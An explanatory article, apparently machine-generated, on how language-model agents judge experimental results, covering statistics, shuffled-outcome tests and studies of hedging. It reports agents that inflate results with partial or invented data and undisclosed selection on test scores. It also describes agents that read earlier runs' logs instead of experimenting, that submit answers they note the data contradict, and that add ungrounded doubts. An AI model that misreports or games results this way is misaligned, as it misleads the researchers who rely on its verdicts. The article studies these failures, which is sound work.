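# Language-Model Agents as Judges of Experimental Results

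## What judging an experiment from its numbers involves

A language model is a program that produces text after learning from a very large amount of it. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, usually a code interpreter. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next step. Agents now run experiments, mostly in machine learning, where the whole experiment happens on a computer. The agent then has to turn a table of results into a verdict, a stated conclusion about whether the claim being tested holds. An agent that is good at running experiments can still be bad at judging the results, and this matters more as fewer people check its verdicts.

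Judging begins before an agent writes up its conclusions, when it chooses which results to keep. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can take a research task to a written paper without human involvement. Both produce several versions of an experiment and make a series of choices among them before writing that their method improves accuracy. Agent Laboratory scores each finished run between 0 and 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 compares a set of candidates together and picks one.

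Language models have a longer record as judges of text than as judges of experiments. A model scores an essay or a chatbot's answer, and researchers compare the score with human opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, puts the agreement between a strong model and human preferences at roughly 80%. It also lists the known biases towards texts in certain positions, longer texts, and texts that resemble the model's own. Human preference is a sensible standard for essays but a poor one for experiments, because whether a drug lowers blood pressure does not depend on what readers think of the write-up. A clumsy report of a sound trial deserves more trust than a fluent report of a broken one. A judge of experiments must also be able to conclude that the data are inconclusive, which a grader of essays seldom needs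 to do.

### What the judge gets to see

A judge may have only the reported numbers and a description of the design, or it may also have the raw data, or even the full logs and code of everything the experimenter ran. At each level of access, the judge can find errors that it could not find at the level below.

A results-only judgement uses only the reported numbers and the design, which are all that most readers of most papers have. From these, a judge can catch a comparison without a control group, a sample far too small for the claim, or an overclaim, which is a conclusion stronger or broader than the results support. The judge can also catch some false numbers. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. For example, an accuracy of 62.5% on 100 questions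 marked right or wrong is impossible because it would require 62.5 correct answers.

A judge who has the raw data, with one row per patient or per question, can find duplicated records, outliers and statistical tests that do not suit the data. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* describes how several systematic reviews concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19. But the spreadsheet behind one of the trials contained repeating blocks of data, which a table of averages would not have shown. Once the suspect trials were removed, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the individual patient data of 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

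An agent that has the raw data may still analyse them badly. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 425 tasks in which an agent receives a scientific question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, runs it and decides whether there is an effect. In one task, a few extreme data points create an apparent link between two properties of tumours. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, identified the outliers but still ran a linear regression and reported a discovery. A test based on ranks, which outliers barely affect, finds no significant link. On the 222 harder tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right decision in 58.3% of attempts, but in only 30.5% did it also report a p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) close to that of the reference analysis. Nearly half of its right decisions therefore lacked a matching p-value. Some of these mismatches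 may not be errors, since more than one method can be defensible and competent analysts of the same dataset do reach different verdicts.

Logs and code show what the experimenter did, including attempts that never reached the paper. Luo and colleagues gave the two systems a classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so no honest method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its twenty runs, which would have looked excellent to a reader who did not know about the flipped labels. The code showed that the system had at times reached such scores by using only part of the dataset or making up a new one, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

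Luo and colleagues then measured how much the extra access helps. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the flaw and half without, and asked an auditor, a second model that checks another agent's work, to tell which were which. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. Even with that access, it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the flaw. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, which may have made them easier to find than natural ones. The auditor was a small Google model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but they still couldn't recover information that a paper leaves out.

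Outsiders usually lack the records they need to reproduce a run. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the necessary random seeds or execution traces. Even a full trace omits steps that happen outside the logging software.

### One table, worked through

Suppose a team claims that a new prompt raises a model's accuracy. The team tests the old prompt on 100 questions and the new one on 100 others, all drawn at random from the same pool. Each group is an arm of the experiment. The model answers 62 questions correctly with the old prompt and 68 with the new one.

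The effect size is the size of the difference, here 6 percentage points. The standard error is the typical chance variation in that difference, here √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −7 to +19 points. This is the range of effects compatible with the data, in the sense that intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The new prompt might therefore improve results a lot or make them worse.

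The p-value, here 0.37, is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two prompts were really equally good. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the prompts are equally good. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, by Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), is a guide to such misreadings, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found them widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A language model trained on human writing could easily have learned them too.

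With the same two percentages but 2,000 questions per arm, the interval shrinks to about 3 to 9 points. The last row below shows a different outcome at that sample size.

| Old prompt | New prompt | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 68 of 100 | +6 | −7 to +19 | 0.37 | inconclusive |
| 1,240 of 2,000 | 1,360 of 2,000 | +6 | +3 to +9 | below 0.001 | supported |
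| 1,240 of 2,000 | 1,220 of 2,000 | −1 | −4 to +2 | 0.52 | not supported |

The verdicts follow a rule that the team should fix before it sees the results. Say that an improvement of less than 3 points would be of no use to anyone. The claim is supported when the whole interval lies above zero, and not supported when the interval rules out any improvement of 3 points or more. It is inconclusive when the interval leaves room both for no effect and for a useful one. (An interval of 0.5 to 2 points would meet both of the first two conditions, a real effect that is too small to matter, and the rule has to say in advance what happens then.)

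The 100-question experiment and the last row both have p-values far above 0.05, so a judge who looks only at significance will treat them alike. Their intervals show that the 100-question experiment provides almost no evidence about the new prompt, while the last row provides nearly conclusive evidence against it. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* quotes the American Psychological Association's publication manual, which advises basing interpretation on point and interval estimates wherever possible, and this difference is a good reason to do so. In the benchmark that Miao and colleagues built, agents can only reject or fail to reject the hypothesis of no effect, so they can't distinguish "not supported" from "inconclusive" in their answers.

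Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size exists. With 100 questions per arm and a true improvement of 6 points, power is about 14%, so about six in seven such experiments would miss the improvement. Reaching the usual 80% takes roughly 1,000 questions per arm, and 2,000 gives about 98%. A judge could have worked out from the design, before anyone ran the small experiment, that it was unlikely to show whether the improvement was real.

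The interval formula also relies on an approximation (the central limit theorem) that is less accurate for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper whose title warns against using that approximation in language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. It does no harm in this case, since Newcombe's method, which works better with small samples, also gives about −7 to +19.

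The answer does depend on whether both prompts were tested on the same questions. They often are, and then the totals of 62 and 68 are not enough without the question-by-question data. If the new prompt corrected six wrong answers and introduced no new errors, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it corrected twenty and introduced fourteen new errors, the totals are the same but the p-value is about 0.39.

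### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

A judge who announces an improvement after the 100-question experiment is deciding on too little evidence. Announcing that the new prompt makes no difference is the same error, though it is less familiar and more easily mistaken for caution.

A judge can also withhold a verdict that the evidence supports. For example, an experiment with 2,000 questions per arm might give a clear result, yet the judge reports only that the new prompt "may potentially" help and that more research is needed. Hedges, or wording that weakens or limits a claim, are often right, but this one would be an ungrounded qualification, a doubt that nothing in the judge's material supports. A test that penalizes only overclaiming will miss this error, and an agent could pass it by calling every result inconclusive.

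Running many tests makes a false positive much more likely. Suppose an agent tries 20 prompts that have no effect, in 20 independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction, which requires the judge to know how many tests there were, is to divide the 5% threshold by that number. For 20 tests, this means requiring a p-value below 0.0025, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%.

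### When hedging is right

Whether a judge should defer depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim carries a loss of 10 units, wrongly rejecting it a loss of 2, and deferring to collect more data a loss of 1. If q is the probability that the effect is real, accepting has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − q) and rejecting has an expected loss of 2 × q. The judge should therefore accept when q is above 0.9, reject when q is below 0.5, and defer when q is between the two.

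These penalties are invented, and different ones would move the thresholds. If the penalty for deferring were more than about 1.7 units, the middle zone would disappear, and the judge should accept above 0.83 and reject below it. The rule also assumes that more data may come; if none will, deferring only delays a rejection.

The probability q depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand and on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. It is not one minus the p-value. For the experiment with 100 questions per arm, the Bayes factor is at most about 1.5, so a judge who started at even odds ends with a q of no more than 0.6 and should defer. With 2,000 questions per arm, the Bayes factor for a true improvement of 6 points against no improvement is about 2,800. Even a sceptic who gave that improvement a one in ten chance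 beforehand ends with a q above 0.99 and should accept.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can supply a usable q, using results-only judgement in biology. A model reads a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells, followed by up to sixteen results from related experiments. It then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading models of 2026, rated the true one higher about three times in four. But on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, neither did significantly better than a forecaster who answers 50% every time. Their probabilities were too low overall, and they also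 moved further in response to single results than the outcomes justified. Using these probabilities in the cost rule would lead to deferring or rejecting where the evidence warrants acceptance. The task differs somewhat from the one at issue here, because the models were predicting the result of an experiment they had not seen, not judging the one in front of them. A small open model that Igoe and colleagues trained on such forecasts gave much better calibrated probabilities, so poor calibration does not look like a fixed limit of language models.

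An agent that reaches a correct probability still has to express it in words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, showed nine models sets of simulated risk estimates and had them pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. They scored how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models chose "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the numbers, and giving them the summary statistics did not help.

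That looks like habitual hedging, though the scores are weaker evidence of it than they appear. Most of the nine models were small. The scoring penalises models that avoid extreme phrases, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concede that some of the restraint may be appropriate when the subject is cancer or floods. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 with a different measure of spread. Still, if a model calls both weak and strong estimates "somewhat uncertain", the phrase doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Ding and colleagues cite a related finding that models often fail to abstain when they are most uncertain.

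### What the numbers alone cannot show

The arithmetic so far depends on the 68 answers marked correct actually being correct and coming from the new prompt. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. If the scoring script marks empty replies as correct and the new prompt produces more of them, measured accuracy rises. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value and the judge becomes more confident in its verdict.

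A mislabelled arm is even harder to spot. If someone swaps the two columns, the difference becomes −6 points, but the interval width and p-value stay the same and the table remains plausible. The table can also look plausible when an agent attaches its numbers to the wrong experiment. A judge might become suspicious because the result is unexpected, but correct results can be unexpected too.

In selective reporting, every published number is correct but other results are left out. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that the COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial, added without disclosure. Agents can also report selectively without anyone intending it. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation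 data, and reversed their scores on the test data, which should play no part in the choice. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. When a candidate is chosen for its test score, that score is likely to be too high, and the finished paper includes only the chosen candidate. The auditor caught 32% of such cases with the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code. A reader without the logs and code would need at least the number of attempts and the policy for choosing among them, both of which Ding and colleagues list.

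## Tests with shuffled, invented and chance outcomes

A model can judge a claim correctly without using the experiment's results. Suppose it learned in training that a certain gene affects the immune system. It will probably call the claim supported when shown an experiment that finds this effect, but it might give the same answer if the table showed no effect. To test whether a model uses the results, researchers alter them, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes as much as it should. The answer can change too little because the model relies on its prior assumptions, or too much because the model gives one lucky or unlucky outcome more weight than a long record.

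### Shuffled outcomes

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, shuffled the outcomes reported to BioDiscoveryAgent. This agent looks for genes that affect some property of a cell, such as its output of an immune-signalling protein. In each of five rounds it names 128 genes out of more than 18,000. Before the next round, a program looks up what happened when biologists switched off each of those genes, reports the measurements to the agent and marks the strong effects as hits. The agent's score is its total number of hits after five rounds.

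In the shuffled version, the program gives each gene the outcome of another gene. The numbers look as realistic as before, but they contain no information about the genes they are assigned to. An agent that learns from its results should find fewer hits than before, while an agent that relies on prior knowledge should find about as many. Each total below is the sum of the average number of hits on five datasets.

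| Model | True outcomes | Shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |

Shuffling the outcomes did not visibly reduce the number of hits the agent found. In nine of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, the agent found slightly more hits with shuffled outcomes than with true ones.

On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 79 hits whether the outcomes were real or shuffled. Picking genes at random found 26, so the model's advantage must have come from what it already knew about genes. Without the shuffled runs, it would have looked like a capable experimenter.

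A shuffling test is informative only if the true outcomes contain something to learn, and these did. Gupta and colleagues gave the same task to two standard statistical methods, which used the small models' numerical representations of the genes. At least one method beat the agent in nine of ten comparisons, in one case by 148 hits to 39.

A model's description of its own reasoning cannot replace such a test. Gupta and colleagues print a run from a related method in which the model wrote that it would update its prior probabilities and pick genes related to the hits. It then repeated the first five hits in the order the prompt had listed them, and left out the gene with by far the largest effect.

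Each total comes from only five runs per dataset and has no error margin, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from true outcomes. Random picking finds about 152 hits across the five datasets, which means that Qwen-2-7B did no better than chance even with true outcomes, and shuffling could do little to lower its total. The finding for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger evidence. However, all three models date from 2024, and the shuffling test covered only genes. Gupta and colleagues also studied searches for molecules, but they did not run this agent on them because it could name molecules that were not in the library.

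### Newer models and the same test

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, ran a similar test at the biotechnology company Owkin and got the opposite result. Their agent tested 100 genes in each of ten rounds, from a library of about 8,000, to find genes that change how a cell looks under the microscope. They repeated the search ten times for each of ten visual features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 hits with true outcomes, 20.4 with no outcomes and 18.4 with shuffled ones (p = 0.003 for true versus shuffled). On four of the ten features, the agent did significantly worse with shuffled outcomes than with none, because it used its results and chose genes from families that the false hits pointed to.

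Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained only 1.7 hits from true outcomes according to the paper's table of means (the abstract gives 0.8), too few to distinguish from chance. About 45% of the genes it named when it had feedback were real genes that were not in the library. The program replaced unusable choices with random ones, so the model could have read its results correctly and still scored as if it had not. When true outcomes do not raise a model's score in a shuffling test, the model may have failed to draw a conclusion, or drawn one and failed to act on it.

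Wainrib and colleagues also made the inference easier by listing in the prompt the name prefixes that occurred most often among the hits. Related genes often share a prefix, so a program had already done part of the pattern-finding. Their data, prompt and models differ from those in the earlier test, and they did not rerun the 2024 models. Their result is good evidence against the general claim that language models cannot learn from experimental outcomes in a prompt, but not against the earlier measurements.

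In most other tests from 2026, current models also responded to the experimental results they were given. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, a paper on gene searches, hiding the hit labels lowered every language model's score. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a model choose training settings for neural networks that solve physics equations. When they swapped the scores among settings the model had already tried, its next proposal changed in every case. Almost any edit to a prompt can change a model's output, so they also tried rewriting the history without changing the values, which had no comparable effect.

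An agent may respond to results without performing better. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compares a model that revises its search plan as laboratory results come in with a model that makes a single recommendation. The difference in how well they ranked candidates was −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to +0.007. This result is inconclusive, and the paper rightly reports no detected advantage for repeated feedback without claiming that the two approaches are equal. *FGSS-BO* (2026) also reports no clear difference between true and shuffled outcomes, but from only six paired runs. Only its hypothesis-tracking component received shuffled outcomes, while other components still had the true ones.

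### From the next experiment to the verdict

These tests score which experiment the agent chooses next, which is only indirect evidence of what it concluded. An agent may try a gene it considers unpromising for the sake of exploring.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) comes closer to testing a verdict. Agents answered scientific questions from datasets, some of which the experimenters had altered so that the evidence for the official answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%. When the evidence was missing, some agents reported that the data did not support an answer, then gave the official one anyway. The Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit in that condition, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent has read the data.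 The sample is small, with 22 tasks repeated three times for the Claude agents, and the agents worked from datasets, so this was not a results-only judgement.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) documents a similar lapse in chemistry. An agent proposed a structure for an unknown molecule. The structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent noted the discrepancy but still submitted the structure as its final answer.

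Difficulty with probability does not seem to be the cause. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models violate the rules for updating a probability when they answer without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models calculate the exact update when someone poses the problem to them. The chemistry example required no calculation, only acting on a mismatch.

In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) measured how much experimental results add to what a model already believes. They gave five models a scientific claim and asked whether it was feasible, meaning consistent with established knowledge and open to experimental test. The models received either the claim alone or the claim with descriptions of the source paper's experiments, their outcomes, or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of feasible and infeasible claims.

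| Model | Claim only | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 57 | 66 | 66 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes help more reliably than descriptions of experiments. That is true of four of the five models, but the largest gain from outcomes over the claim alone is only 4 percentage points, and two models do slightly worse. All five do worse with outcomes than without when measured by the correlation between their answers and the correct ones.

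The gains look larger on another set of claims, where outcomes raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for four of the models. But every claim in that set is feasible, so a model can also score higher by answering "feasible" more often. Descriptions of experiments without outcomes probably led some models to do this. With those descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79% to 98% on the all-feasible set but fell from 60% to 55% on the mixed one, and the Gemini and Grok models show the same pattern.

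These tests do not establish that the models ignored the outcomes. The models were given short extracts, which may have left out the facts that decided a claim. Mohammadi and colleagues checked only a sample of the extracts against the papers. The models also had to answer "feasible" or "infeasible", even when the outcomes addressed only part of the claim and the best answer would have been "inconclusive". Because the claims came from real papers, a model might have seen some of the answers in training, although the researchers tried to select claims published after each model's training data ended.

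### Worlds with invented laws

Prior knowledge is of little help to an agent if the laws of nature are made up. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) presents five simulated worlds with such laws, built at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five laws that differ from those on Earth, so the agent has to abandon what it expects when its measurements contradict it. The agent gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to design experiments, run them and submit a theory.

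In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. But no model could have recalled these laws from training, and an agent that ignored its measurements would have had to guess them. These worlds are therefore better than any real dataset as evidence that current models can draw correct conclusions from results.

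The scoring is generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of solving a world in one run would solve it at least once in three runs about 66% of the time. They also did not subtract points for false laws. As they note, a model that finds three laws and invents two more can score the same as one that finds three and invents none. The score therefore measures discovery but not overclaiming, which matters at least as much in a judge. Outsiders cannot check the worlds because Rowstron and Chadha keep the details secret to prevent them from ending up in training data.

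In early runs, agents that could reach the logs of previous attempts sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the laws from new experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated the runs from each other.

Most of the five worlds contain little random noise. In a separate task, agents searched for a good alloy using noisy measurements, so a mediocre mixture could look excellent by luck. Some versions of the agent could write general advice for later runs, such as to repeat promising measurements. Surprisingly, this helped little on its own.

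### A chance failure and the lesson written from it

When results are noisy, a model can make the opposite mistake and read too much into one result. In the biology forecasts that Igoe and colleagues collected, models changed their predictions too much after single results. The error could last longer when an agent keeps notes, because a conclusion drawn from one unlucky run may guide many later runs.

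In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in October 2026 with 256 synthetic worlds and 11 models. Each world is a routine task, such as backing up data, with two tools that cost the same and differ only in how often they work. A log shows the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

The most important condition starts with a scripted earlier run in which the better tool fails by chance. The model reads an account of that run and writes a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. A new session of the same model then receives the full log, the information that the previous run failed, and the lesson, and names the tool it would use first in the next run.

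In one world within these ranges, the better tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs and the worse one in 144 of 240. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any runs, the estimated chance that the next run succeeds, after s successes in n runs, is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the better tool this is 205/242, or about 0.847. One more failure makes it 205/243, or about 0.844. If the worse tool runs once more and succeeds, its estimate is 146/243, or about 0.60. The failure should lower the better tool's estimate by about a third of a percentage point, and the choice between the tools should stay the same.

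The models usually chose the better tool. After a report that the previous run had failed, sessions that also read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson had little effect by itself, since sessions that read it after a report of success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The models were nearly always right when they had only the log and the latest result. The mistakes appeared when a written interpretation of the failure accompanied the report of it, even though the interpretation added no new observation. The experiment can't show whether the lesson's advice caused the mistakes or whether mentioning the failure a second time would have been enough.

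One of the printed examples shows how a lesson can be misapplied. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should switch to the other tool at once if the first one fails, which is sensible within a single run. In the next session, the model applied this advice at the start of a new run. It chose a tool that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309, although part of its stated reason was that failures are independent.

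### When a failure might mean something

Half of the logs included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. Nakayashiki measured how much more the choice depended on the previous outcome with a lesson than with an irrelevant note. The difference was 4.2 percentage points in worlds with the statement and 18.1 in worlds without it, so most of the headline effect comes from worlds where a failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had broken.

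If a broken tool in the world above always fails and stays broken, switching is the better choice only when the chance that the tool is broken, given the failure, exceeds about 29%. At that point, its chance of succeeding next time is 0.71 × 0.85, or about 0.60, which matches the other tool's. A working tool fails 15% of the time, so by Bayes' rule switching is better only if the reader put the chance of a breakdown at roughly 6% or more before seeing the failure. That seems high for a tool whose log has been stable for months and which the prompt describes as operational today, but it isn't absurd, so Nakayashiki treats switching as a clear error only where the log states independence.

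Chance successes by the worse tool had almost no effect. Sessions then chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The wording of the instructions may explain why chance failures had more effect. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation directly. The scripted runs also differ in that the agent gives a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

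### Differences between models and instructions

Nakayashiki tried two other ways of asking for the lesson. One adds three sentences to the standard instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The other uses the same instruction after both successes and failures, and lets the model say that nothing needs to change. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

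| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson that judges the decision | Lesson from the shared instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
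| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Few of these models were close to the average of 11.6%. Three never made the mistake, and one made it in more than a third of the worlds. Each model read only lessons that it had written itself, so the table doesn't show whether a model's mistakes came from how it wrote the lessons or how it read them. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was to be expected and did not make the choice wrong, so that lesson contained nothing to mislead its later session.

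Both changes to the instructions reduced the average, to 7.5% and 3.1%, but neither worked for every model, and both had little effect on Mistral Large 4. A model that resists bad advice in general can still be misled by its own lessons. When the note was only an order to use the worse tool, with no reason given, Kimi K3 never obeyed and Grok 4.7 obeyed in 4 of 1,024 answers. Yet lessons misled both models in more than 10% of worlds.

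In all 256 worlds of this test, the right response to the latest result was to carry on as before, so an agent could get a perfect score by ignoring every outcome, as the 2024 agents seemed to do in the shuffled gene searches. Nakayashiki did not include failures that signalled a real breakdown, so we don't know whether the changed instructions make models better at judging failures or just less likely to learn from them. A fair test would also need results that should change the agent's judgment.

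The task is also much narrower than judging an experiment. The session had to name one of two tools and could not say the evidence was unclear or ask for more runs. It read only one lesson, once, while a working agent may collect many.

Nakayashiki, the preprint's only author, used language models for most of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 helped design the experiment, wrote and ran much of the code and drafted the paper, and GPT-6.1 Sol criticised the design and the results. Both are among the three models that never made the mistake. Favouritism in the scoring is unlikely, because it followed a fixed rule based on which tool each session named, and no model graded the answers. Nakayashiki also published the protocol before the main run and released all the records afterward. But the choice of tasks and wording could still favour the models that helped develop them, and no outside human reviewer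 has assessed the study.

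## What models write when given only a paper's results

An agent can read its results correctly and still report them badly, by adding needless doubts or omitting important limitations. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the results of published papers, had them write the paragraphs that interpret those results, and counted the doubts in those paragraphs. This is the closest published experiment to a test of how models hedge when given only numbers.

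The material came from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers that first appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they were written without chatbots. For the 16 papers that propose a new method, a model compiled an evidence sheet listing the task, the method, earlier work, the set-up and every reported result with its exact numbers, but not the authors' interpretations. One sheet covers a method for finding relations between things named in a text. The method scored 87.35 on one test set, against 86.70 and 87.50 for two rivals, and the sheet notes that one rival did better. Twelve models then wrote paragraphs from each sheet, including an analysis of the results and a discussion of what they mean. Their instructions named a leading conference and ruled out invented results, but did not mention reviewers.

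In a separate task, the same models rewrote 77 original paragraphs from all 20 papers. Each time, the model saw one paragraph and a sentence about its place in the paper, and had to make the paragraph hold up under peer review. Writing from a sheet of results is close to judging from results alone, while rewriting is closer to editing, and scores from the two tasks cannot be compared.

Even the sheet task is a weaker test than one with mock results. The results are real, nobody set the correct verdict in advance, and Liao and colleagues did not alter any numbers to see whether the hedging changed. The papers have also been public for years, so the models' training data may have included their conclusions.

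### How the doubts are counted

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared every sentence with the material the writer had. It counted a sentence as an ungrounded qualification if the sentence denied that the results show something, raised a limitation that was not in the material, or confined a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Limitations that were in the material, such as a rival method performing better, did not count. The score is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words.

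To check the coder, Liao and colleagues planted 441 sentences of known type in the authors' paragraphs. The coder correctly flagged 97% of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged only 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations.

However, the score counts every denial, correct or not, so it measures how much a model qualifies its claims but not whether it was wrong to do so. Suppose a sheet reports results on three English datasets, and a model writes that they do not establish that the method works in other languages. That statement raises the score even though it is true and some readers would want to know it.

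The rewriting task allows a second measure because the rewrite can be compared with the authors' claims. The coder listed each claim in the original and recorded whether the rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped it, or confined it to the tested settings. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite weakens or confines it. It counts as retracted if the rewrite states that the authors' version is false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

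### Writing from the evidence sheet

GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the eight OpenAI models in the experiment, hedged far more than any other model. The table shows ungrounded qualifications per 100 words for some of the writers, in the sheet task only.

| Writer | Result analysis | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.04 |
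| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The papers' authors | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Astra's score of 0.52 equals about one ungrounded qualification per 190 words of result analysis. Every discussion it wrote contained at least one. No other model scored above 0.12 in result analysis, so language models in general do not seem to hedge heavily on numbers. Each figure comes from only 16 texts, one per paper.

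Liao and colleagues argue that a lack of results cannot explain Astra's doubts, because the sheet lists the unfavourable results along with the favourable ones. This argument is incomplete, because a sheet has no error margins or repeated runs if the paper reported none, and a judge who correctly pointed this out would still score higher.

Claude Opus 5.5's score of 0.00 is also hard to interpret. Overclaims do not add to this score, and the researchers did not track claim strength in the sheet task, so the model may have claimed exactly what the numbers support, or it may have overclaimed.

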